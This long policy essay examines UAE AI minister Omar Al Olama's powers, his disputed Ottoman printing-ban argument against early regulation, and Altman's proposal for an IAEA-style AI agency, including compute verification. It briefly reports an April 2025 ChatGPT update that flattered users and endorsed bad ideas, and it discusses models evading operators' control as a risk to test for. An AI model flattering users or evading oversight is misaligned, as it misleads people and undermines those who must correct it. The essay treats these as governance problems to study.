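The size of Al Olama's operation is hard to judge because neither his official biography nor the 2026 announcement of the authority he now chairs gives staff numbers or a budget. The national strategy presents his office mainly as a broker that arranges partnerships, helps other ministries use AI in their projects and trains people. The ministries keep their own responsibilities. He also chairs the Artificial Intelligence and Blockchain Council, which oversees the strategy across all the emirates, although carrying it out depends on many federal and local bodies.

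His office also published ethical principles and guidelines for AI in 2022, which built on earlier work by Dubai's digital government office. On 30 July 2024 it adopted a national charter for all sectors that develop or use AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted AI Office Charter for Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The charter calls for the highest safety standards, protection of privacy and action against algorithmic bias, which occurs when a system produces unfair results for some groups of people. It also stresses human oversight to correct a system's errors.

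Companies do not have to follow these principles, which limits their usefulness. The UAE Government's *The UAE Charter for the Development & Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes itself as a "guiding framework", and Mondaq's legal commentary *The UAE Artificial Intelligence And Data Authority* classes it as non-binding. A developer that ignores the charter may still break a law, such as one on cybercrime, but the charter itself imposes no penalty.

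The 2017 strategy promised a law on the safe use of AI, but according to Mondaq, the UAE still had no comprehensive AI law after the reforms of June 2026. Companies instead face data protection and cybercrime laws, industry-specific rules and separate regimes in the financial free zones. The federal data protection law of 2021, which Al Olama's biography lists among his initiatives, still lacked detailed implementing regulations.

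### The changes of 2020, 2023 and 2026

In July 2020, Sheikh Mohammed reorganised the government and planned to replace half of its service centres with digital platforms within two years. He also added the digital economy and remote work to Al Olama's portfolio. Dubai Media Office's *The UAE government ministers sworn in* listed the digital economy before AI in his new title. The additions suited a time when many people were working from home because of the pandemic, and they tied the post more closely to economic growth.

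In February 2023, a week before Musk's second conversation at the summit, Al Olama became director general of the Prime Minister's Office while keeping his ministerial duties, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces cabinet reshuffle*. In a system where a few senior figures make the main decisions, regular access to the prime minister can matter more than a large department. That access makes it easier for him to get a proposal heard, but it does not make him a regulator.

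His formal powers grew most in June 2026, when Sheikh Mohammed approved an Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority and made Al Olama its chairman. The Authority absorbed his own AI office, the digital government division of the telecommunications regulator and the federal data office. It answers directly to the cabinet. It can propose laws, set standards for managing data and AI, and ensure that federal bodies follow them, according to Zawya's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority*.

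This gives him real power over how the federal government uses AI. For instance, the government's AI agents must already connect to a central logging system called the agent control tower. Mondaq warns against assuming that the Authority can regulate private companies directly, because the government has not published any such powers or said whether they will follow. The Authority could still influence suppliers by buying only systems that pass certain tests, but a company that did not sell to the federal government could ignore those tests.

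Other officials outrank him even within the federal government. In April 2026 the prime minister renamed an existing cabinet committee the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a vice president and brother of the country's president, chairs it. The council reviews legislation and supervises federal AI programmes, according to WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council* (2026). Sheikh Mansour also oversees the plan to move half of government services and operations to AI agents within two years, and Al Gergawi leads the taskforce carrying it out.

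Under the plan, ministers' performance assessments will depend on their ability to adopt the new system and their speed in meeting its standards, according to WAM's *Under directives of UAE President and in world first* (2026). This gives them a strong reason to move quickly. Ministers who delay an unsafe agent may look slow even if they are doing their jobs well. It is unclear whether the assessments also reward caution.

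Al Olama's influence abroad comes largely from speaking for the state. He joined a United Nations advisory body on AI in 2023, and Al Bayan reported that he represented the UAE's president at the UN's dialogue on AI governance in July 2026. He can support an international agreement there and help shape its text, but other leaders would decide whether the UAE signed it.

### Where Abu Dhabi decides

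The country's most advanced AI work is done in Abu Dhabi, largely outside the minister's chain of command. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre owned by the emirate's government, develops the Falcon language models. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, builds data centres and has helped develop Arabic-language models. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence also trains large models, sometimes with G42.

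In January 2024 Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, acting as ruler of Abu Dhabi, created the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, which sets the emirate's policies on AI research, infrastructure and investment. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, is another of the president's brothers. He is also the national security adviser and the chairman of G42, so he helps to set policy and leads one of the main companies affected by it. Two months later Abu Dhabi launched MGX, an investment company for AI and semiconductors, also chaired by Sheikh Tahnoun. MGX has invested in OpenAI and xAI.

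| Body | Level | Created | First chairman | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council | Abu Dhabi | January 2024 | Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed | Policy on research, infrastructure and investment |
| MGX | Abu Dhabi | March 2024 | Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed | Investment in AI and chips |
| Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development | Federal | April 2026, from an older council | Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed | Review of policy and supervision of federal AI programmes |
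| Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority | Federal | June 2026 | Omar Al Olama | Standards, data and digital services for federal bodies |

Al Olama's official biography lists about a dozen positions besides his ministerial post, but not a seat on the Abu Dhabi council. His closest formal tie to a model builder is his seat on the university's advisory board, and advisers do not normally decide which models a university trains.

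His public statements fit this division of labour. He told Al-Monitor that the UAE should not be a follower in the AI revolution and "need[s] to take the lead". In the TIME interview, he said the country could not compete with the United States and China and probably never would want to. The two statements are consistent if leading means using AI widely and testing it early, which is what his office promotes. They fit less well with Abu Dhabi's ambitions, since it has spent heavily on models and the computing capacity to train them.

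Real authority over frontier AI would include the power to demand information about a model in training, order safety tests, stop the model's release and punish a developer that refused to comply. The European Union has some of these powers under its AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. Al Olama has no published power of this kind over Emirati developers, and certainly none over an American lab's work in the United States.

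Abu Dhabi's leaders could stop a project at an institution they own or refuse to finance one elsewhere, but they would be acting as owners and investors with money at stake. The American government also has some control, because Abu Dhabi's large data centres need advanced American chips that can't be exported without its permission. Its conditions mainly protect American technology and security interests, and a dangerous model could still meet them.

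### Whether a country needs an AI minister

In the TIME interview, Al Olama defended having dedicated AI ministers by comparing AI with energy. He said nobody needed an energy ministry when people burned wood and coal, but every government appointed an energy minister once production and distribution became essential. He thought AI had become just as important.

The history fits his comparison less closely than he suggested. Britain created a Ministry of Fuel and Power in 1942 largely to manage coal. His main point still holds, because governments do tend to appoint a minister when a technology becomes important to many parts of the economy at once. But energy policy also shows the risk of having one body both promote a technology and regulate it. In 1974 the American Congress decided to break up the Atomic Energy Commission, partly because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its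 safety. The UAE avoided this problem in its own nuclear programme by setting up a regulator in 2009 that was separate from the company that would own the power plants. If AI is like energy, there is a case for a minister to promote it and a separate body to regulate it, but the UAE has so far created only the minister.

Other governments have adopted the idea since 2017. France appointed a secretary of state for AI and digital affairs in September 2024, and Canada named Evan Solomon its first AI minister in May 2025. Kazakhstan created a ministry for AI and digital development in September 2025.

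A dedicated minister gives foreign governments and companies a single contact, and gives the cabinet someone who follows AI full time. Al Olama's long tenure also helps, because he has had nine years to learn the job and meet the people who run the frontier labs. He has been able to stay partly because the UAE's government does not face competitive national elections. In France, the AI portfolio had already passed to a second person by October 2025.

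The Emirati record gives weaker support to the claim that an AI minister improves coordination. Al Olama gave coordination as the main reason for having an AI minister, yet in 2026 the government still found its responsibilities for AI, data and digital services split among three bodies. Mondaq describes the earlier arrangement as flexible but prone to fragmentation and gaps. The merger may show that the minister eventually succeeded, but it also suggests that for more than eight years the title alone was not enough to coordinate the government's work.

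Critics of such posts can point out that AI belongs to no single department. A health ministry understands medical devices better than an AI minister, and a central bank knows more about automated lending. A new minister may duplicate their work or give the impression that somebody is in charge when nobody has new powers. The minister can also end up promoting the industry. Soon after his appointment, Solomon said that Canada should emphasize warnings and regulation less and the economic benefits more.

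Kazakhstan is a partial counterexample, because its president signed a general AI law in November 2025, two months after creating the ministry. But parliament had begun work on the bill before the ministry existed, so the law was not entirely the ministry's doing. Britain tests frontier models without a dedicated AI ministry, through an institute it set up in 2023 inside its general technology department. At first, the institute depended on labs to grant access voluntarily and had no power to block a release, but it hired technical staff who could check the labs' claims about their own systems. A country worried about catastrophic risk would gain more from that expertise, backed by legal powers, than from a cabinet title.

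## The minister's printing-press argument against early regulation

Al Olama's main argument against regulating AI early is that the Ottoman Empire banned the printing press out of fear, and the Middle East lost its lead in science as a result. He says governments would repeat the mistake by overregulating AI. He has told the story since at least 2019. Historians have found no copy of any such ban, although the Ottomans did restrict printing in Arabic script.

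### The story and the argument

In November 2019 Al Olama spoke in Dubai at a programme run by the business school IMD. He said the Middle East was the most advanced region in the world from 813 to 1455, but then banned Gutenberg's press for fear of fake religious texts, while every other region embraced it. "Today we are still paying the price," he said, according to IMD's *Whoever leads the AI race will lead the future, UAE minister says* (2019).

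He gave a fuller version on 28 November 2023 at the Fortune Global Forum, a business conference in Abu Dhabi. *World's first AI minister likens risk of overregulation to calligraphers* (Hetzner, 2023) reports three reasons he gave for the sultan's ban. Calligraphers feared for their jobs. Religious scholars warned that people would print false Qurans and corrupt society. The sultan's advisers did not know what the press would do, so they suggested banning it, watching what happened elsewhere and then reconsidering. Al Olama matched these to worries about AI causing unemployment and misinformation, and to fear of the unknown.

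Some details change between tellings. In the 2023 speech, as recorded in Fortune's *Insight from the UAE’s minister for A.I. on the tensions* (2023), he said that the region's lead lasted until 1550 and the ban lasted 189 years. In an undated interview, Oxford Business Group's *Omar Al Olama, Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence*, he said that every civilisation except the Arab world had welcomed the press.

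The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Ottoman rulers banned printing because they feared what it would do to jobs, religion and society.
2. The ban cost the Middle East its scientific lead.
3. AI is like printing, because it is very useful and arouses the same fears.
4. Governments that overregulate AI out of fear will therefore make their countries fall behind.

### Whether the sultans banned printing

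The earliest known source for the ban is André Thevet, a French priest who claimed in 1584 that Sultan Bayezid II had forbidden the Turks to use printed books in 1483, on pain of death, and that Selim I had confirmed the order in 1515. Kathryn Schwartz's *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017) traces the rumour from early modern Europe to nineteenth-century Ottomans and twentieth-century historians. She argued that it began with Europeans trying to explain what they saw as Ottoman inadequacy, according to her summary in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman sultans ban print?* (2023).

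Other historians also reject the story. Sabev (2025), in *The Müteferrika Press*, reports that nobody has found archival evidence for the two decrees, and Reese (2022), in *Manuscript and Print in the Islamic Tradition*, calls the ban a "persistent myth". A missing document is weak evidence on its own, since many records from the period have not survived. The printing that the Ottomans tolerated is better evidence. Ayalon, in *The Arabic Print Revolution*, gives the dates of the early presses:

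| Language | Place | Opened |
|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | Istanbul | Mid-1490s |
| Armenian | Istanbul | 1567 |
| Greek | Istanbul | 1627 |
| Arabic, for Christians | Aleppo | 1706 |
| Turkish in Arabic script, for Muslims | Istanbul | Licensed in 1727 |

Jewish exiles from Spain were therefore printing in the capital little more than a decade after Bayezid's supposed decree. In 1588 Sultan Murad III ordered his officials to protect two European merchants who imported printed books in Arabic, Persian and Turkish, after people had seized their goods. The order, which *Printing banned by Islam?* (Pearse, 2009) reproduces in translation, suggests that using a printed book did not carry the death penalty.

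The minister's version has other problems. The Ottomans did not conquer Syria and Egypt until 1516 and 1517, so neither decree could have applied in Damascus or Cairo at first. The licence of 1727 came 212 years after the 1515 decree and 244 years after the 1483 one. Not everyone outside the empire adopted the press early, either. Muslims in Iran began printing in Arabic type only in 1817 or 1818, according to Sabev.

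The Ottomans did, however, limit printing in Arabic script. The French naturalist Pierre Belon, who was in Istanbul in the 1540s, wrote that Jewish printers there could not use Arabic type. In 1634 a Jewish book collector said this was "because the Turks do not want it". The historian John-Paul Ghobrial has suggested that rumours of a general ban grew out of restrictions like these.

Al Olama is also partly right about the motives. Ottoman officials probably confiscated and destroyed a Quran printed in Venice in the 1530s because it was full of errors. The 1727 licence excluded religious books, and the first officially approved Ottoman printed Quran appeared only in 1874. The concern about false scripture was therefore real, though often about foreign printers' mistakes rather than deliberate forgery.

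The evidence about jobs is weaker. Luigi Ferdinando Marsigli, an Italian count who stayed in Istanbul in the late seventeenth century, wrote that the Turks avoided printing to protect their copyists. But he also denied that anyone had banned it, so his account supports the motive the minister gives but contradicts the minister's main claim that there was a ban. Ayalon gives Marsigli's figure for the copyists as 80,000, which would have meant that about one working man in three made books for a living. Ayalon considers this implausible and doubts that the copyists had a guild strong enough to keep the press out. Giovanni Battista Donado, a Venetian envoy, rejected the jobs explanation in 1688. He thought the Turks feared that contact with Christians would profane their texts.

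There is no comparable evidence for the advisers who wanted to wait and see. Ayalon found that Ottoman writers hardly mentioned printing before the eighteenth century. Two seventeenth-century writers described it as a foreign practice without discussing whether the empire should adopt it. The advisers matter to the argument because they are the people in the story who most resemble today's advocates of caution about AI.

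Pearse defends a weaker form of the traditional view. He accepts that the decrees may never have existed but says "there was plainly a ban in practical effect", since Muslims did not print before 1727 despite repeated approaches from foreigners. This is a fair point, because Ibrahim Müteferrika, a convert to Islam who founded the press licensed that year, needed a religious ruling and a decree from Sultan Ahmed III. If printing a Turkish book required the sultan's consent, rulers could hold the technology back without a formal ban.

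### What happened after printing became legal

Printing spread slowly even after the sultan allowed it, which suggests that a ban had not been the main obstacle. Ayalon counts 24 titles printed in Istanbul between 1727 and 1800, with about 13,000 copies in total. European printers had produced some 30,000 titles and at least 15 million copies by 1500. The empire's chief religious authority had ruled that printing offered "great advantages", so religious opposition does not easily explain the slow start either.

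Demand for printed Arabic books seems to have been low. In the 1590s the Medici press in Rome printed Avicenna's medical encyclopedia in Arabic. A French scholar later saw a copy in an Istanbul bookshop. The owner had long been unable to sell it, though it was much cheaper than his handwritten copies. An eighteenth-century inventory in Florence still listed 810 unsold copies of the Avicenna and 1,967 of an Arabic Euclid. The books were also hard to distribute in the Middle East, so readers' tastes were not the only reason they went unsold.

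Readers had an alternative to print, since scribes produced cheap pamphlets by hand, in the hundreds and perhaps thousands. European Arabic type was often ugly and full of mistakes. Müteferrika said that earlier plans for a press had failed because nobody had the skills to run one. Historians have not agreed on how much each explanation matters.

It is also uncertain how much the late arrival of printing contributed to the loss of the region's scientific lead. In his licence, Ahmed III blamed the disappearance of books on wars, including the Mongol invasions and the loss of Muslim Spain. The Mongols sacked Baghdad in 1258, almost two centuries before Gutenberg's press. By the dates Al Olama gave in 2023, the Middle East also stayed ahead for 67 years after Bayezid's supposed ban. Printing contributed a great deal to European science, and a region that printed little must have lost something,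 but the late arrival of printing was at most one of several causes of the decline.

### The economic case for the minister's story

The best academic support for Al Olama comes from *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (2010), by the economists Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin. The paper argues that the Ottomans regulated printing heavily but adopted firearms quickly, and attributes both choices to the ruler's desire for tax revenue, which people pay more willingly when they consider him legitimate. Religious authorities supplied much of the sultan's legitimacy, and printing threatened their influence. Guns increased his revenue and strengthened the army that supported him.

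In their model, the ruler's revenue is the economy's output multiplied by the share he can collect:

Revenue = β₀S₀ × θe^(γθ)

Here S₀ is output before the invention, and β₀ sets the level of the ruler's share. θ (theta) is how productively he lets society use the invention, where 1 means he suppresses it. γ (gamma) is the invention's effect on his legitimacy, which is negative if it undermines him, and e is a constant of about 2.72.

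Suppose an invention could quadruple output, so that θ can rise to 4, and γ is −0.5. If the ruler suppresses the invention, his revenue is 0.61 times β₀S₀. If he allows it freely, his revenue falls to 0.54, because he collects a much smaller share of a larger output. He does best at θ = 2, where he gets 0.74. He therefore permits some uses and forbids others, and society gets only half the output it could have. If γ is below −1, he bans the invention altogether.

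The model explains how a government could block a technology that would benefit its people, which is what Al Olama warns about. But the ruler in the model acts to protect his income and has no concern for public safety. This is a reason to be suspicious of a government's own interest in a technology, whether the government blocks it or promotes it. The model also assumes that free use always increases output. That is a reasonable simplification for printing, but people who fear catastrophic risk deny that it holds for AI.

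### Whether printing is a good model for AI

People disagree about how much AI regulation is too much, though almost everyone would agree that governments should not "overregulate", since the word means "regulate too much". A two-century ban on printing is weak evidence about the effects of a three-month safety test. The licence of 1727 was itself a form of regulation, since it restricted the subjects Müteferrika could print and appointed four scholars to oversee the proofreading. Printing flourished in Europe even though authorities there also censored books.

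A printing press copies whatever a person sets in type, and although a book can spread a dangerous idea, someone has to read it and act on it. An AI agent can carry out a series of actions by itself, some of which its operators may not have foreseen. Printing is therefore a reasonable comparison for unemployment and misinformation, and to some extent for misuse, but not for loss of control, because a press does not pursue goals.

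The argument also includes the harm from delay but leaves out the harm from an irreversible accident. Countries that adopt a technology late can often catch up, as the UAE did with most twentieth-century industrial technology, but nobody could undo a permanent loss of control over AI. Delay can also do irreversible harm, since patients may die while waiting for a better diagnostic tool. The comparison depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much a given rule would reduce that risk, and the history of the printing press doesn't provide either figure.

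Leaded petrol is an example of the opposite mistake, in which governments waited for clear proof of harm while millions of people were exposed. It went on sale in the United States in 1923. Several workers who made the lead additive died of poisoning the next year, and doctors warned that exhaust fumes might slowly harm the public, but officials decided that there were no good grounds for a ban. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol only in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. By then it had damaged the brains of children around the world.

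The history of nuclear power supports both sides. Strict rules and public fear have slowed its growth in many countries, and air pollution from the coal that some of them burned instead has killed far more people than reactor accidents have. But the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 showed what can happen when safety is poor. The UAE set up its nuclear regulator before it had any reactors, and it now gets about a quarter of its electricity from nuclear power, so strict early rules did not make it fall behind. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because engineers elsewhere already had decades of experience with reactors.

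### The best reply for the minister

Much of Al Olama's case does not depend on the story about the sultans, including what Bayezid II did in 1483. The opportunity-first framing rests on the claims that AI will bring large benefits, that officials who do not understand it will write bad rules, and that bad rules are hard to remove. These claims support the national strategy's method of using AI first and writing rules afterwards.

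The case is strongest for a country that mainly uses models built by others. If such a country restricted AI in its hospitals and schools, it would lose the benefits without slowing any frontier lab abroad, and its people would still be exposed to a catastrophe that began elsewhere. A small state acting alone might gain very little safety from strict rules on use.

This reply is less convincing for the UAE as a whole, because Abu Dhabi builds models and invests in frontier labs. It is also poor advice for governments in general, because if each left restraint to the others, none would restrain the labs, not even the governments with the power to do so.

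### What he proposed up to 2025

Al Olama did support some regulation, calling in 2018 for "flexible legislation" to govern how people use AI, according to Ajman University's *Artificial Intelligence is key for human development, says Omar Al Olama* (2018). This approach regulates uses, such as diagnosing patients or driving cars, and leaves the underlying technology free to develop. Such rules can be specific because, for example, a health regulator can recognize a bad diagnosis.

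He also wanted officials to understand AI before they regulated it. In 2019 the government was training 100 of them. He told Fortune that by late 2023 more than 400 officials, all directors or above, had taken an eight-month course with the University of Oxford. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, he complained that some players were approaching AI "with ignorance", according to GZERO's *Understand AI first, then regulate, urges UAE AI minister*.

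Training officials is useful whatever one thinks of the risks. But requiring it before regulating is difficult, because the models keep changing while officials study them. Some rules also help governments learn. If a lab must report serious incidents or share its test results, officials find out things that no course could teach them. Governments can introduce such duties early and decide later whether they need stricter limits.

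Al Olama rated his outlook a five on a scale from one (most pessimistic) to ten (most optimistic). He said people should be concerned about any official at four or below, or at six or above. Balance is a sensible aim for someone who has to listen to both enthusiasts and critics. But a single scale can't represent the view of someone who expects AI to do a great deal of good and still thinks a small chance of catastrophe justifies strict rules. An official who must stay at five also cannot respond to new evidence.

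For workers, he proposed "three Rs": reskill, retool and retire. People whose jobs disappear would train for other work, those who keep their jobs would get AI tools to make them more productive, and those too old to retrain could retire early. He wanted them to feel that they had a choice, and said governments must protect the public from the effects of competition between private companies. Hetzner does not report who would pay for this. Early retirement would be easiest to offer to Emirati citizens in government jobs, but most workers in the UAE are foreigners, whose right to live there usually depends on having a job.

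He told Fortune, as he had told TIME, that no country could deal with AI alone. He compared it with climate change because the harm crosses borders, few experts are available, and delay makes the problem bigger. The point about delay seems to conflict with his story about the printing press, in which the mistake is acting too soon. The two are compatible if he wanted early talks between governments and later restrictions at home. But talks do not protect anyone until they lead to commitments, and he did not say how governments would know when to impose restrictions.

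The minister's proposals deal most fully with unemployment. Rules on use can also reduce ordinary accidents and some misuse, such as a bank's reliance on a biased lending program. Such rules do less against a criminal who ignores them. Because they apply only once a system is in use, they also come too late to prevent a loss of control that begins inside a lab. His proposals in these years did not include a power to inspect labs.

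## Sam Altman's 2024 proposal for an international AI agency

On 13 February 2024, Altman told the summit that the world would at some point need a global system for the most powerful AI models. He compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, and suggested a one-day conference in the UAE to discuss the idea. Al Olama, who was interviewing him, immediately promised to arrange it. Altman has repeated the comparison several times since, usually with the United States leading the effort.

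### The conversation in Dubai

Altman spoke by video to a packed auditorium at the Madinat Jumeirah resort, according to The National (2024). The organisers had scheduled 20 minutes for "A Conversation with the Founder of ChatGPT" (World Governments Summit, *Sam Altman*, 2024). Al Olama recalled an earlier meeting with Altman in Los Angeles, in 2016 or 2017, at which Altman, alongside Musk and others, had described what AI could do and some of its dangers, according to the transcript in *Societal Misalignments Worse Than Killer Robots?* (2024).

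Al Olama described the dangers of AI as something that "the fearmongers and the opportunists talk about", and asked Altman what kept him awake at night. Altman said it was "all of the sci-fi stuff", but he was less interested in killer robots in the street than in "very subtle societal misalignments". He meant that AI systems would be used throughout society and that "through no particular ill intention, things just go horribly wrong". He called the bad outcomes significant and real, though he expected things to go "tremendously right".

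Altman gave no example of a subtle misalignment, but his own company produced one the following year. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed some of their bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew it within days and admitted that it had not tested specifically for flattery before release. Nobody had meant any harm, but slightly bad advice to hundreds of millions of people could do a lot of damage without any single event for an investigator to identify.

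This kind of harm lies between an accident and social disruption, and an audit before release is a poor way to catch it. Auditors can check whether a model will help someone make a pathogen, but the effects of flattery on a society appear only after many people have used the model for months. An agency would need to keep monitoring models after release, as medicines regulators do with drugs. The agency Altman had proposed earlier in the conversation was better suited to addressing loss of control than the danger he said he worried about.

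Altman proposed the agency when Al Olama asked which single regulatory decision he would make if they swapped jobs for a day. Altman first suggested a regulatory sandbox, then asked to change his answer. He thought it was good that countries would try different rules, but said the most powerful AI systems would have "truly global impact" and would need a global system like the IAEA.

Reports differ on what Altman said next. Gokulan (2024), in *WGS 2024*, quotes him as saying that auditing and safety measures were "crucial" before deploying superintelligence or AGI. In the transcript and in The Circuit's *Sam Altman*, he instead asks what sort of auditing and safety measures people would want in place first. He took it for granted that checks should come before deployment, but he did not propose any.

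Al Olama then asked whether the efforts of the United Nations, the G7 and the G20 were enough. Altman said debate was still healthy, but that within a few years the world had to move towards an action plan with "real buy-in". Pressed for details, he replied, "I honestly don't think that is for OpenAI to say." The Associated Press report carried by Newsday (2024) summarised this as a view that the industry should not lead when governments regulate it. That summary is fair, although Altman added that OpenAI had contributed plenty of ideas. He gave the ministers in the hall little to work on, even though OpenAI had published a fairly specific outline nine months earlier.

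The same report noted that the conversation did not address local concerns, including the UAE's tight control of speech and the spying allegations against G42. These concerns matter to the proposal because an inspection agency relies on people inside a lab or a government being free to report what they see.

### The promised conference

Altman said the UAE would be well placed to lead discussions "for a bunch of reasons", but he did not list them. According to the transcript and *OpenAI's Altman reveals deepest AI fears, hopes to UAE audience* (van Zyl, 2024), he wanted to bring together "leaders from around the world". *Dubai* (Abdulla, 2024) has "experts" instead. The two versions imply different meetings, because experts could draft a plan but could not commit their countries to it as leaders could. Al Olama answered "Consider it done", and Altman said he would love to come.

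It remains unclear whether the conference took place. Neither man mentioned a date on stage, and Altman did not refer to the conference when he raised the IAEA again in New Delhi two years later. The promise was for a meeting about global oversight of the most powerful systems, so an ordinary AI session at a later summit would not fulfil it.

In October 2024 the UAE cabinet approved the country's official stance on international AI policy, which Al Olama's office had written with an assistant foreign minister's office, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Cabinet approves UAE’s stance on AI Policy* (2024).

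One reason to choose the UAE is its nuclear history. In 2009 it promised the United States not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and in return gained access to American nuclear technology. It also accepts IAEA inspections. Emirati officials could therefore tell other governments from experience what a country gives up and gains under such a system. However, Abu Dhabi now has money in some of the labs that an AI agency would inspect.

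### What the minister had already said

The Circuit reported that Altman and Al Olama had both previously recommended a body like the IAEA. This is right in substance for Al Olama, although *UAE calls for global coalition to police artificial intelligence* (Warner, 2023) does not quote him naming the agency. In May 2023 he told a forum run by The National that if a country enriches uranium to weapons grade, "whether they disclose or not, the world knows", and that he wanted "the same level of rigour" and of oversight for AI. The IAEA's inspectors are the ones who check for such enrichment.

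Altman had just told American senators that the IAEA was a precedent for global rules on AI when Al Olama said that countries like the UAE could not wait for business leaders to work out a plan with lawmakers. He argued that even with the best safeguards in the world, the UAE would suffer if AI went wrong in China, the United States or Britain. That is a good argument for international oversight, and it applies to nearly every country.

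Altman overstated how well the nuclear system works. Iraq hid a large weapons programme from inspectors until after the Gulf War of 1991, and an exiled opposition group revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. His call for nuclear-style rigour came only six months before he told the Fortune forum that overregulating AI would repeat the mistake of the printing press. The two views are consistent if he wants strict global oversight of the most dangerous development and light national rules on everyday use. But he did not say which work would fall under which rules, or who would do the checking.

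In October 2023, Al Olama joined the UN's 38-member advisory body on AI, according to The National's *UAE minister Omar Al Olama to serve on UN's high-level AI Advisory* (2023). The body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), proposed a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. It did not recommend an agency at that stage, but said a stronger institution with powers of verification and enforcement might become necessary if the risks grew. At the dialogue's meeting in Geneva in July 2026, Al Olama called for an independent judiciary so that institutions like the UN could shape the future of AI (The National, 2026). A court could rule on a breach such as a secret training run only after someone else had found it.

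### How the IAEA works

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international nuclear agency in December 1953, and the IAEA began work in 1957. Its two main tasks under its founding treaty, the Statute, are to spread the peaceful use of nuclear technology and to check that countries do not divert material from peaceful use to weapons. The agency calls these checks safeguards.

A country's duty to open its nuclear plants to inspectors comes from a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, not from joining the agency. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires every party without nuclear weapons to sign such an agreement covering all its nuclear material. The five countries that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) accept inspections only at civilian sites that they volunteer.

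A state under full safeguards declares how much nuclear material it has, where it keeps it and how each plant is designed, and reports every change. Inspectors visit to count and weigh the material, take samples and compare the results with the state's accounts. Between visits, the agency relies on seals and cameras. It looks mainly for the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that could make one bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235.

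These rules at first focused on what states declared, which is how Iraq escaped detection. In 1997 the agency adopted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, including to some places where a state has declared no nuclear material. The protocol applies only to countries that agree to it.

If inspectors find a breach, the agency's board of 35 countries can tell the state to fix it and report the matter to the UN Security Council. Only the Council can impose binding UN sanctions, and any of its five permanent members can veto them. The board reported North Korea in 1993. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The board reported Iran in February 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December.

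The IAEA also publishes safety standards for reactors, but national regulators decide whether a reactor may start and when it must shut down. In nuclear power, those regulators would handle the question Altman had asked in Dubai about what should be in place before anyone deploys a superintelligence. The IAEA's inspectors check whether a country is secretly doing something it promised not to do. A system for governing AI built on the nuclear example would need both national regulators and international inspectors.

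### What an AI version would check

*Governance of superintelligence*, which Altman published in May 2023 with his OpenAI colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an international authority for any project above a set threshold of capability or resources such as computing power. The authority would inspect systems, require audits, test whether labs met safety standards, and restrict how they deployed and secured their models. The power to restrict deployment goes beyond any power the IAEA has over reactors. The authority would concentrate on threats to human survival and leave other matters, such as what a chatbot may say, to individual countries.

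Their text also suggested tracking computing power and energy use. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which are physical objects that people can count. In this scheme the chips take the place of uranium:

| Step | Nuclear safeguards | A possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Declare | Nuclear material and plant designs | Advanced chips, data centres and planned training runs |
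| Measure | Kilograms of uranium and plutonium | Computing operations, electricity use and results of safety tests |
| Inspect | Weighing, sampling, seals and cameras | Chip counts, power meters, training records and tests of the model |
| Judge | The IAEA's board | A board of member states, advised by technical staff |
| Enforce | States and the Security Council | National regulators, exporters of chips and the Security Council |

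Measurements are less informative for AI than for nuclear material. Twenty-five kilograms of uranium-235 has much the same military significance in any country, whereas two models trained with the same computing power can differ greatly in what they can do. An agency could use computing power to decide which projects to examine, but it would have to test the models to learn how dangerous they were.

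### One training run, from declaration to release

Suppose a treaty requires labs to declare any run of more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's frontier AI law, SB 53. A lab plans to use 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and in practice achieves 40 per cent of that:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations

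The run is three times over the threshold, so the lab declares it to its government, which informs the agency. The declaration gives the site, the number of chips, the planned length of the run, the security measures and the tests the lab will perform. Inspectors visit before training starts and check the chips against the list.

They also install a power meter. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the site should draw 140 megawatts. A reading of 200 megawatts would suggest about 43,000 undeclared chips. But a reading of 140 megawatts would not prove that the lab was honest, because the lab could run a secret job on some of the declared chips.

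*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by Yonadav Shavit, describes a way to detect secret training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and the lab would record how it trained the model. Inspectors could then repeat only short stretches of the training to see whether the records matched the snapshots. If a secret job took up 1 per cent of the chips' time, 300 random checks would have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one moment of it.

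During and after training, specialists would test whether the model could evade its operators' control or help people make biological weapons or break into computers. If the model failed, the national regulator would forbid its release or order the lab to stop training it. If the government refused to act, the agency's board could report it to the Security Council. The Council would be unlikely to penalize an American or Chinese lab, since the lab's own government could veto the measure.

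### Objections and replies

A thief could move a copy of an AI model more easily than a bomb's worth of uranium, which is heavy and traceable. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. An agency would therefore have to act before the weights left the lab.

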